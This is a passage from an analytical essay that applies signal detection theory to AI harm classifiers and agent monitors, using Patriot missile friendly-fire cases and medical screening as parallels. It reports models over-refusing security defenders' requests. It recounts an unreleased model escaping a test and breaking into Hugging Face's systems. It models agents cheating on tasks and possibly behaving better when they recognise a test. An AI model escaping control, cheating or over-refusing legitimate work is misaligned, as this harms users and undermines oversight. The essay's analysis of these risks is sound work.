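With the weaker classifier, the cap nearly triples the total cost because 30 more harmful requests get through. With the better classifier, the company can keep the cap and catch almost as many harmful requests as the weaker one catches without it. The better classifier under the cap also has a lower total cost than the weaker one at its ideal threshold.

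Real models show a similar gain. *BioFirewall* (2026) records how often Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences when asked to screen them for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6% respectively, which corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 1.3 to 2.2. The difference in toxin refusals could be due to chance, but the drop in refusals of harmless sequences is far too large for that. As in Gondil's experiment, though, these figures measure the models' refusals rather than their skill at recognising harm.

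### Applying the rule to a real score

The first form of the rule needs calibrated probabilities, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out. If a classifier is calibrated, about one in a hundred of the requests it scores at 1% should be harmful. Many classifiers rank requests correctly, but their scores can't be used as probabilities.

Even a calibrated score can be wrong for live traffic if developers trained the classifier on a different mix of requests. Elkan derives a correction that, in terms of odds, multiplies the classifier's odds by the real odds of harm and divides by the odds of harm in the training set. If half the training requests were harmful, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the corrected probability is only about 0.09%. That is still well above the worked example's threshold of about 0.01%, so the system should block the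 request. A score of 50% falls right at the threshold, but only because of this example's costs, base rate and training set.

Elkan's correction assumes that harmful requests look the same in live traffic as in training and that only their frequency has changed. This assumption fails when attackers find new ways to disguise harmful requests.

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a method that avoids calibration. Developers try every threshold on a labelled set of cases, add up the costs of the mistakes at each one, and keep the threshold with the lowest total. This works for any score that ranks cases well. The proportion of harmful cases in the labelled set must match the real proportion, or the developers must reweight the set. A few unusual harmful cases can also shift the result.

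### The costs of fratricide and of avoiding it

Fratricide does damage beyond the deaths it causes. A Center for Army Lessons Learned list, reproduced in an Office of Technology Assessment study, includes reluctance to operate in poor visibility, hesitation to call on supporting weapons, and loss of initiative. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of that study, reports that some military analysts think these effects outweigh the direct losses. Nobody had measured them, though, and the study found no battle whose outcome a friendly-fire mistake had clearly reversed.

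Hesitating to fire can be dangerous. At the Battle of Cape Esperance in the Second World War, an American admiral feared that his ships were shooting at each other, so he ordered them to cease fire and flash their recognition lights. The guns stopped for four minutes, in a battle where one cruiser had fired 80 heavy shells in the first two minutes. The lights also showed the Japanese where the American ships were.

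Enemies also exploited this fear. In January 1945, German tank crews near the town of Osheim waited to fire until an American barrage began. The Americans mistook the German shells for their own falling short and halted the barrage.

In the formula, C_FR is a fixed cost per mistake. In combat, a false alarm can also make soldiers slower to fire on real enemies later, so its cost includes additional misses. A refusal can have similar delayed effects if it drives users to a model with weaker safeguards.

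Some officers made the comparison explicitly. One who served in Vietnam said he accepted up to 5% casualties from his own side's artillery during an assault. He expected the enemy to inflict another 5%, but 15% if the barrage stopped too early. He could compare the two mistakes easily because both caused casualties among his own men. AI companies can rarely measure both kinds of error in the same unit.

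The harm from holding fire is also harder to trace. After the Gulf War, critics alleged that overly strict identification rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down an American jet. The Department of Defense was unsure but believed a surface-to-air missile had hit the jet.

### Security defenders refused help

False refusals can be harmful in computer security because defenders have to study the attacks they are trying to stop. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender, so every refusal counted as false. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024.

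The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rates varied much more by task.

| Task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. Defenders who mentioned their authorization, for instance by saying they were on the defending team, were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). When the researchers had a language model remove the mention, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. But in the one example they print, the rewriting also changed other wording, so removing the mention may not explain the whole drop.

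These rates are probably too high. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about malware could easily contain either, which would inflate the rates for the same tasks and words that seem to cause refusals. In a check of 200 replies, this method counted 50% as refusals and human judges counted 35%. That sample must have contained an unusually large share of refusals, so we can't use it to correct the 12.2%.

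Campbell (2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale AI's research site, but the figure in the paper also includes vague answers and deflections. He also argues that most safety benchmarks measure only whether a model helps when it shouldn't. That criticism is fair, but his own test contains no attackers, so it measures only whether a model fails to help when it should.

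The paper also doesn't show how much refusals harmed the defenders. It describes a comparison of each team's refusal rate with its competition score but doesn't report the result. The best evidence of harm is a single incident that Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, described in 2026. That July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its usual commercial model refused to help. Switching to GLM-5.2, a model its staff could run themselves, delayed the response. Cisco Talos doesn't say how long the delay lasted, and most security teams couldn't have switched so easily.

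Attackers can choose a freely available model from the start, as Cisco Talos also observes. This weakens the case for refusing on both sides of the formula, because refusals delay defenders and prevent less damage. The argument is weaker where the refusing model is much more capable than the free ones, since attackers then lose capability by switching.

### When the costs are hard to pin down

The formula requires the ratio of the two costs, and the best threshold is sensitive to that ratio. The table varies only the ratio, keeping the base rate of 1 in 10,000 and d′ of 3 from the worked example.

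| Cost of a missed harm, in false refusals | β* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 49% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 77% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 98.8% | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99.9% | 51% |

Rare catastrophes make the ratio especially uncertain because there are no records of disasters that haven't happened from which to estimate their probability. Suppose one missed harmful request in a million leads to a disaster as bad as 10 billion false refusals, and the rest do no damage. The average missed request is then as bad as 10,000 false refusals, as in the worked example. If the real chance of disaster is one in 10,000, the average rises to a million and the system should refuse half of all legitimate requests. If it is one in 100 million, the average falls to 100 and the system should refuse about one legitimate request in a thousand.

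One sensible response is to stop relying on a single ratio. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) argues for judging classifiers across a range of thresholds and base rates. A company could do this and look for a classifier that performs well over every ratio it considers plausible.

Any threshold that blocks some requests and allows others implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors, whether or not anyone chose it. This is true even though some people would object that no number of disappointed chemistry students equals one poisoning. Kaivanto and Steel note that the implied ratio would justify the threshold but doesn't reveal what the people who set it believed. The ratio is still a useful check, because a company that finds it indefensible has a reason to move its threshold.

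The formula also adds up the harms from both errors as if they fell on the same person. A tank commander risks his own life if he hesitates and other people's lives if he fires on friendly forces. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, ground troops therefore often assume that a threatening unknown target is hostile. An AI company has a similar but weaker incentive to refuse requests, because a publicized disaster would damage its reputation, while most refused users just leave.

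False refusals also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam set, but 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder set written for specialists. This difference is hard to see in an average over all traffic because few users are chemists. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so specialists stand to gain most from better sensitivity.

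Attackers also react to the threshold, although the formula treats the supply of harmful requests as fixed. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns studied airport screening that adds some randomness to who gets a quick check, so that terrorists can't count on one. With a d′ of 2, a moderate amount of randomness nearly doubled the expected cost of errors. Randomness could do more harm on a chatbot, where a refused attacker could resend the same request until it got through.

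### Capping one kind of error

Many organizations avoid estimating costs by fixing one error rate in advance. They might allow at most 0.1% false refusals, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and catch as much harm as possible within that limit. *The False Discovery Rate for Statistical Pattern Recognition* (2009) notes that this approach and the cost-based one both put a threshold on the likelihood ratio and differ only in how they set it.

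A cap on false refusals is easy to apply because it requires a large sample of harmless requests, which developers have, but no estimate of how common or serious harm is. As a result, the threshold doesn't adjust when either changes. If harmful requests in the worked example became ten times as common, the cost-based rule would accept a false-alarm rate of 23%, while a capped system would stay at 0.38%.

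The same cap also implies different priorities for different classifiers. In the worked example, a cap of 0.38% is ideal at a d′ of 3 if a missed harm is as bad as about 300 false refusals, and at a d′ of 4 if it is as bad as about 700. A company that upgrades its classifier but keeps its old cap therefore changes its implied priorities, probably without noticing.

Fixing a maximum miss rate has the opposite effect, because innocent people bear the whole burden of the uncertainty. Scurich and colleagues calculated that if an airport lets at most 1% of risky passengers into the quick lane, about 90% of low-risk passengers must go through ordinary screening at a d′ of 1, and about 62% at a d′ of 2. In the worked example, a 1% limit on misses would mean refusing 25% of legitimate requests at a d′ of 3 and 5% at a d′ of 4.

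A limit on misses is also hard to verify, because developers can measure the miss rate only on attacks they know about, and it may be much higher on attacks nobody has tried yet. Such a limit makes most sense for harms so severe that almost any number of false refusals is acceptable.

A company could impose both limits and release only a system that meets both. Keeping false refusals below 0.38% and misses below 1% would require a classifier with a d′ of about 5. If no available classifier comes close, the company has to relax a limit, improve the classifier, or send doubtful cases to a reviewer.

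### Separate thresholds for separate harms

A single threshold makes little sense for a system that screens for both nerve agents and insults. When costs differ from case to case, the formula gives each case its own threshold. In Elkan's card-payment example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it exceeds about 2%.

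A harm classifier can similarly give each category of harm its own score and threshold. The worst harms don't always need the lowest β*, because they may also be the rarest. If one harm is a hundred times as bad as another but also a hundred times as rare, β* is the same for both.

Separate thresholds have their own problems. False refusals add up, so a system with ten categories, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, could refuse up to 3.8% of legitimate requests. Each category also needs its own test cases, and the most dangerous categories tend to have the fewest. Attackers also gain a reason to disguise a request as one from a more lenient category, for example by presenting a question about poisons as one about crime fiction.

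Categories can also be too broad. "Cybersecurity" includes both log analysis and writing attack code, and a threshold suited to one would be wrong for the other. Thresholds could instead depend on the user, with a higher threshold for verified security staff. This would require proof of identity from outside the conversation, since anyone can claim to be authorized.

### Who should choose the ratio

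Swets and colleagues describe HIV tests whose manufacturers set the thresholds without publishing their reasons. One test caught 95% of infections with a 17% false-alarm rate, and another caught 92% with a 5% rate. The tests were first used to screen donated blood, where a false alarm wasted a pint of blood. The thresholds stayed the same when the tests were later used to diagnose people, although a false alarm then meant telling a healthy person that they might have HIV.

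Customers don't necessarily choose better thresholds. Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems often specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms. The Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down their collision warnings because they badly distracted pilots and controllers. Leaving the choice to individual operators can be even worse. In a U.S. Air Force study of technicians looking for cracks in metal, false-alarm rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%.

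Cisco Talos argues that the organization using a model should control the model's safeguards. This is reasonable when both missed harms and false alarms would hurt that organization, as when a coding agent might delete the organization's files. It is much less reasonable for biological weapons, where the victims of a missed harm would mostly be people outside the organization. The organization would have a strong incentive to set the threshold too high.

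An AI company's estimate of how bad each error is could easily reflect the company's own interests. The figure of 400 in the tuberculosis example came from a 1971 study whose questions covered the value of a correct diagnosis to patients and society, but also its effect on the doctor's self-esteem, reputation and fee. *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* (Herzog, 2016) adds that decision makers in health care are often unaware of the ratio they apply, or reluctant to reveal it.

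Developers, public authorities and customers should probably divide the work. Developers are best placed to measure hit rates and false-alarm rates, and they can use the formula in reverse to calculate and publish the ratio each threshold implies. For harms that fall on outsiders, a public authority could set an acceptable range for that ratio after hearing from the people affected by each kind of mistake, including the defenders and chemists who face the most false refusals. Customers could make that choice for harms that fall mainly on them.

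## Base rates and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a U.S. Army system that uses radar and guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Measured against all the friendly aircraft in the sky, its false-alarm rate was far lower than that of any harm classifier described so far. The Army still found the result unacceptable, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

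### The two shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that as the aircraft began its descent, the battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent a coded IFF (identification friend or foe) query, which friendly equipment should answer, and got no reply. Its crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

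The battery's computer recognized anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered the many types of missile in use worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, attributes the breadth to the Army's practice of sending Patriot units all over the world. A company that ships one harm classifier with one threshold to every customer has the same problem.

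The crew's training had also focused on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on recognizing false alarms. According to the inquiry, they had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study, puts it at under ten seconds. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

After this loss, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before anything fired. On 2 April a command post received a report of a ballistic missile, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready". According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the officer meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order amounted to an order to fire. A Patriot missile hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18 returning from Baghdad and killed the pilot.

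Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. Hawley blames electromagnetic interference for a false track. In his account, there was no ballistic missile, and the Patriot missile's seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for one. But CNA (2018), a research organization that works for the U.S. Navy, reports that the system classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile, even though an early-warning plane was tracking it as friendly. If Hawley is right, the false alarm did not come from misclassifying an aircraft, so the number of friendly aircraft is the wrong denominator for the error rate.

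### An error rate of 18%, or of one in a million

U.S. Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Fratricides were 18% of engagements, a rate Hawley calls unacceptable.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, considered how many chances for error there had been. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and 60 Patriot units were watching the sky, so there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If every unit had observed every flight once, the total would have been about 2.46 million.

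| The two shootdowns as a share of | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible observations | 2.46 million | 0.00008%, or 1 in 1.2 million |

The 18% is the share of engagements that were wrong, so precision was 82%. The two smaller figures are false-alarm rates. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) draws the same contrast and concludes that even very unlikely failures become nearly inevitable with enough exposure.

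The observation figure is a rough guess, because no unit could have seen every flight and each radar would have looked at the same aircraft many times. With only two events, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the rate per flight runs from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. The count also leaves out mistakes that did not lead to a launch. On 24 March a Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16, whose pilot disabled the battery with a missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

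Still, the false-alarm rate was very low by the standards of harm classifiers. A system that wrongly engaged 1% of friendly flights would have shot down 410 aircraft. At 0.1% it would have shot down 41, more than four for every enemy missile. Patriot would have needed a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 450,000 flights to reach 99% precision.

The nine-out-of-nine hit rate is uncertain because Patriot may have failed to engage other missiles that it should have. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the Army recorded at least 23 Iraqi ballistic and cruise missiles, of which Patriot engaged nine. Four others flew outside the range of any battery, and one exploded shortly after launch. The Army gave no official explanation for the remaining nine. A military spokesperson quoted in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*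 said that crews had held fire on six missiles because of where they were going to land. The hit rate was between 50%, if Patriot should have engaged all nine unexplained missiles, and 100%, if all of them were harmless.

The Army still had good reason to use Patriot. Commanders feared chemical warheads, and the system would have saved more lives than it took if the nine missiles would otherwise have killed at least four people between them. But the Army could also have chosen stricter settings. These would almost certainly have spared the Tornado and still stopped the missiles, because tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have affected the engagement of ballistic missiles. It is less clear that stricter settings could have done the same for the F/A-18, because the computer reported it as a ballistic missile, the threat Patriot was there to stop.

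### How many anti-radiation missiles did Iraq fire?

Iraq probably fired no anti-radiation (radar-seeking) missiles, though the evidence is indirect. Neither the Defense Science Board's summary nor the British one mentions any, and the Army's count of 23 covers only ballistic and cruise missiles. Anti-radiation missiles are normally launched from aircraft, and the Los Angeles Times reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. The anti-radiation missile that hit a Patriot battery came from an American F-16.

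Splitting the 11 engagements by what the computer reported gives a different picture from the overall precision of 82%.

| Computer's report | Engagements | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Anti-radiation missile | 1 | 0 | 0% |

If a threat never occurs, every alarm about it is false, however good the detector. On the night of the shootdown, the crew could not have known that the threat would never occur, because the invasion was days old and Iraqi aircraft might still have taken off. Each day without an Iraqi flight made an anti-radiation missile less likely, so crews should have wanted more evidence before firing at an apparent one.

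A harm classifier that covers several categories can likewise have good overall precision even when nearly every block in one category is a mistake. This is most likely for the rarest harms.

### Settings for a heavier attack

Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. The Defense Science Board said heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But in Iraq, Patriot crews faced nine missiles amid 41,000 friendly flights.

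One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would have been almost nothing friendly. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly, and under its early guidance, crews were not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the Army used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and became confident in it.

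In the previous section's formula, β* is proportional to the odds against a target being hostile. Those odds are 1 to 1 when half of all targets are hostile, but they were about 4,600 to 1 in Iraq. If the harm from each type of error was the same in both settings, the evidence needed to justify firing in Iraq should have been about 4,600 times as strong, measured as a likelihood ratio.

The Board recommended repairing the encrypted form of IFF, which had already performed badly in many training exercises, and improving the exchange of information between air-defence systems. In signal detection theory, both changes would raise sensitivity. The Board also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. An unidentified object inside a corridor is almost certainly a friend, so crews can use a different base rate there. The Board wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions,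 with new software, displays and training to match. Making Patriot slower to fire everywhere would have been risky, since the Board expected future enemies to attack with missiles and aircraft at the same time.

The Air Force took a blunter approach during the war. After the F/A-18 was lost, it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to ask. The order ended the false alarms but would also have prevented most later intercepts, and it did no damage only because no more missiles came.

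A later Army manual, described in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, allows crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only manually. Crews still typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. This division makes sense if aircraft are mostly friendly and missiles mostly hostile. But it relies on the computer to tell them apart, and in 2003 the computer identified both aircraft that were shot down as missiles.

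### Bayes' rule for flags

The arithmetic behind these results applies to any detector. Suppose N cases arrive, and call the base rate p, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. There are p × N harmful cases, of which the detector flags H × p × N. There are (1 − p) × N harmless cases, of which it flags F × (1 − p) × N. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

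This is Bayes' rule, which the previous section gave in terms of odds:

precision/(1 − precision) = [p/(1 − p)] × (H/F)

H/F is the likelihood ratio of a flag. For Patriot, if we count by flights and accept the hit rate of 100%, this ratio was 20,500. Multiplying it by the initial odds of 9 to 41,000 gives odds of 4.5 to 1, or 9 correct engagements for every 2 mistakes.

The next table shows precision for a detector with a hit rate of 90%.

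| Base rate | False alarms per correct flag, if F = 1% | Precision, if F = 1% | Precision, if F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 111 | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,111 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

When harm is rare, keeping precision the same requires a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate for each tenfold fall in the base rate. Catching more harm barely improves precision. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, raising the hit rate from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Even with false refusals capped at 0.38%, as in the previous section's example, precision at that base rate could not exceed 2.6%.

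A threshold with low precision can still be right, because a missed harm may be bad enough to justify hundreds of false refusals, as in the previous section's example. Precision matters more directly when people must review every flag, because it determines how much time they spend on false alarms.

Agreement among several detectors can overcome a low base rate, but only if their errors are independent. In the F/A-18 case, two batteries and a command centre all concluded that they were tracking an Iraqi missile. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), military investigators found that the matching reports had made the operators "increasingly confident".

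Suppose each report had a likelihood ratio of 100. Given the prior odds in Iraq, one report would raise the probability of a real missile to about 2%, and three independent reports would raise it to 99.5%. But if the same interference or aircraft had caused all three reports, the second and third would add almost nothing, and the probability would stay near 2%. Developers who combine several monitors run the same risk if the monitors share training data or an underlying model.

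### Why a half-harmful test set misleads

Developers often test classifiers on sets in which half the cases are harmful, because this gives them plenty of both harmful and harmless cases. The hit rate and false-alarm rate from such a test can hold in live traffic, but a threshold chosen to minimize errors or the resulting losses on the test generally won't minimize them there.

Suppose a company considers a missed harm 100 times as bad as a false refusal, and its classifier has a d′ of 3. The company tries every threshold on a test set and keeps the one with the lowest weighted sum of errors. It then launches the classifier on traffic where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful.

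| Threshold chosen for | Hit rate | False refusals per million requests | Missed harms per million | Total cost, in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of requests harmful | 99.9% | 514,000 | 0.1 | 514,000 |
| 1 in 100 harmful | 93% | 67,000 | 7 | 67,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 harmful | 49% | 1,200 | 51 | 6,300 |
| No classifier | 0% | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |

The threshold chosen on the test set where half the requests were harmful does about 50 times as much damage as having no classifier. It worked well on that test, where refusing half of the innocent requests was justified if it meant catching almost every harmful one. Users would notice that many wrong refusals within minutes. The threshold chosen on the more realistic test set, where 1 request in 100 was harmful, also does more damage than no classifier, but its 7% refusal rate is easier to mistake for caution.

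If the classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities, the company can correct them without a new test. The previous section gave Elkan's correction as a multiplication of odds. With logarithms it becomes an addition:

corrected log-odds = classifier's log-odds + ln[p_live/(1 − p_live)] − ln[p_train/(1 − p_train)]

p_live is the base rate in real traffic, and p_train is the base rate in the data used for training and calibration. If half of that data was harmful, the last term is zero. If 1 in 10,000 live requests is harmful, the middle term is −9.2, so the company subtracts 9.2 from every score.

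It can instead leave the scores alone and raise the threshold by 9.2 in log-odds. In this example, given how bad each kind of error is, the classifier should block any request with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful, which is −4.6 in log-odds. On the uncorrected scale, the threshold becomes +4.6, or a score of 99%.

Correcting for the base rate also fails if harmless cases look different in live use than they did in testing. The Tornado was following the published procedure for its approach, but the Ministry of Defence found that the planners had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The aircraft's descent towards its base matched the profile of an attacking missile. A chatbot launched among toxicologists would have a similar problem, because their harmless questions would score higher than those in the test.

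### Monitors for AI agents

If some AI agents misbehave more often than others, a flag from the same monitor means something different for each of them.

Suppose a company uses the same monitor on five agents that cheat on their tasks at very different rates. The monitor flags 90% of runs with cheating and 1% of runs without it.

| Agent | Runs with cheating | Correct flags per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Precision | Unflagged runs with cheating |
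|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8% | 7 | 10 | 42% | 0.1% |
| B | 4% | 36 | 10 | 79% | 0.4% |
| C | 8% | 72 | 9 | 89% | 0.9% |
| D | 50% | 450 | 5 | 99% | 9.2% |
| E | 60% | 540 | 4 | 99% | 13% |

The monitor has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate on agents A and D, but a flag on agent A is more likely to be wrong than right, while a flag on agent D is almost certainly correct. Anyone who judged the monitor by its precision would therefore think it worked much better on agent D.

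The last column shows the opposite trend. With agent A, about one unflagged run in 1,200 contains cheating. With agent E, about one in eight does, so the lack of a flag offers little reassurance. Very high precision can therefore be a bad sign, since it may mean only that the agent misbehaves often.

A company that measures how often an agent cheats in tests still does not know how often it will cheat in the company's own work. A test scenario has to give the agent some opportunity to cheat, and many ordinary tasks may offer none. If agent A's 0.8% came from a test and the agent cheated a hundred times less often in real use, the monitor's precision would fall from 42% to 0.7%. The real rate could also be higher, for example if the work is harder than the test or the agent behaves better when it recognizes a test.

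The false-alarm rate also needs a unit, as it did for Patriot. A monitor that checks every action has many chances to be wrong in a single run. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action, a run of 200 harmless actions has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. To keep false alarms to 1% of such runs, the monitor would need a rate of about 0.005% per action. If a developer reports "0.1% false alarms" without saying what the percentage refers to, readers can't tell whether the monitor is excellent or nearly useless.

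### Estimating an unknown base rate

The Army could count many of its misses after the war, because people usually notice the explosion when a missile gets through. A company may never learn that its chatbot helped a poisoner or that its agent faked a test result. Reviewing flagged cases does not uncover these misses, because it reveals only the harm that the classifier caught.

One shortcut uses the overall flag rate. Flags come from both harmful and harmless cases, so the flag rate equals pH + (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

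p = (flag rate − F)/(H − F)

With the monitor above, a flag rate of 1.71% implies a base rate of 0.8%. But when harm is rare, this estimate is very sensitive to errors in the assumed false-alarm rate, because most flags are false alarms. If the real false-alarm rate were 1.5% instead of 1%, the same flag rate would imply a base rate of 0.24%.

A safer method is to audit a random sample of the traffic that the classifier did not flag. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 runs and the monitor flags 1,712 of them. Reviewers check every flag and confirm 720 cases of cheating. They then draw 5,000 of the 98,288 unflagged runs at random and find 4 more, which implies about 79 missed cases among all the unflagged runs. The base rate is therefore about 799 in 100,000, or 0.8%, and the monitor's hit rate is about 720 in 799, or 90%.

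The audit thus also measures the hit rate on real traffic, which no test set can do. Because the estimate rests on only four cases, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the number of missed cases runs from about 21 to 201. The base rate is still fairly well determined, at 0.74% to 0.92%, because most of the cheating was flagged, but the hit rate could be anything from 78% to 97%.

Rarer harms require much larger samples. If reviewers check n random cases and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 unflagged requests are harmful, they would have to review about 300,000 and find no harm. Reviewers can save effort by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed harms are most likely, and giving each of those cases less weight when estimating the overall rate. They still need to sample some cases with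 very low scores, because a well-disguised attack may score as low as an innocent request.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and when the base rate of cheating is low, even rare mistakes can distort the results. If reviewers wrongly judged 1 harmless run in 1,000 to be cheating, the audit of 5,000 runs would produce about five false discoveries alongside the four real ones, more than doubling the estimate of missed cases. Having a second reviewer independently check every apparent discovery would remove most of these errors and take little work, since there would be only about nine to check.

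An estimate also goes out of date when attackers find a new trick or the company changes its model. In the example above, replacing agent E with agent A would cut the base rate 75-fold. To keep using a threshold chosen for agent E, the company would have to subtract about 5.2 from the log-odds of every score.

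## When friend and enemy look alike

In modern wars, the scores of friends and enemies often overlap because the two sides look alike. Some opponents wear no uniform, and allies may carry unfamiliar equipment. Bryant and Smith designed their shooting game to test how people respond when some friends look partly like enemies, or the reverse.

### An experiment with borrowed cues

The 30 participants were staff and students at a Canadian defence research centre or people from local universities. Each played an infantry soldier in a fixed position while figures walked through a city scene one at a time. Four cues distinguished the two sides.

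| Cue | Friend | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (easy to notice) | Canadian camouflage | Olive |
| Rifle (harder to notice) | C7 | AK-47 |
| Direction (easy to notice) | Away from the participant | Towards the participant |
| Pausing (harder to notice) | Pauses for 1–2 seconds | Keeps moving |

Everyone played ten blocks, each with ten friends and ten enemies. In the first and last blocks, every figure had all four cues of its own side. In each of the other eight, two figures from one side had one cue from the other side. For example, two friends might wear olive, or two enemies might carry C7 rifles.

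Hit rates exceeded 80% in every block, and false-alarm rates ranged from about 15% to 25%. A hit rate of 85% with a false-alarm rate of 20%, for example, gives a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about −0.1. The study shows d′ and c only in graphs, where every block's average c is within 0.5 of zero. Hit rates and c varied significantly between blocks, but false-alarm rates and d′ did not.

Bryant and Smith concluded that participants could tell friend from enemy equally well throughout, but changed their threshold for firing. In their account, participants became slightly more willing to fire when enemies carried friendly cues, and much less willing when friends carried enemy cues.

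They seem to have the direction of c backwards. In their formula, given earlier, a negative c means readiness to fire, but their text treats it as reluctance. When friends wore olive, carried AK-47s or walked towards the participant, c was more negative than in the first block, so people fired more readily in those blocks. The hit rates fit this reading, since the only block with significantly more hits than the first was the one in which two friends walked towards the participant.

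Participants may not have moved their threshold. Giving some friends an enemy cue shifts the friendly curve towards the enemy one. This also moves the midpoint from which c is measured, so c falls even if the threshold stays the same. Disguising enemies has the opposite effect. In six of the eight altered blocks, c shifted in the direction this predicts. The two exceptions were the blocks that altered pausing, and the study's descriptions of which side pauses are inconsistent. Its schedule of blocks lists enemies, but elsewhere it is friends. All of these shifts are uncertain, since no block's c differed significantly from that of the first block.

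The evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is also weak. The test result printed for d′ is identical to the one for the false-alarm rate, which looks like a copying error, and the printed statistics imply an analysis of 24 people, not 30. Also, only two figures in twenty were changed. If participants shot 20% of ordinary friends but 40% of friends in olive, the false-alarm rate for the whole block would rise only from 20% to 24%, and two blocks had to differ by about 7 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The study gives no separate rates for the altered figures, so it could easily have missed a doubling of the risk to them.

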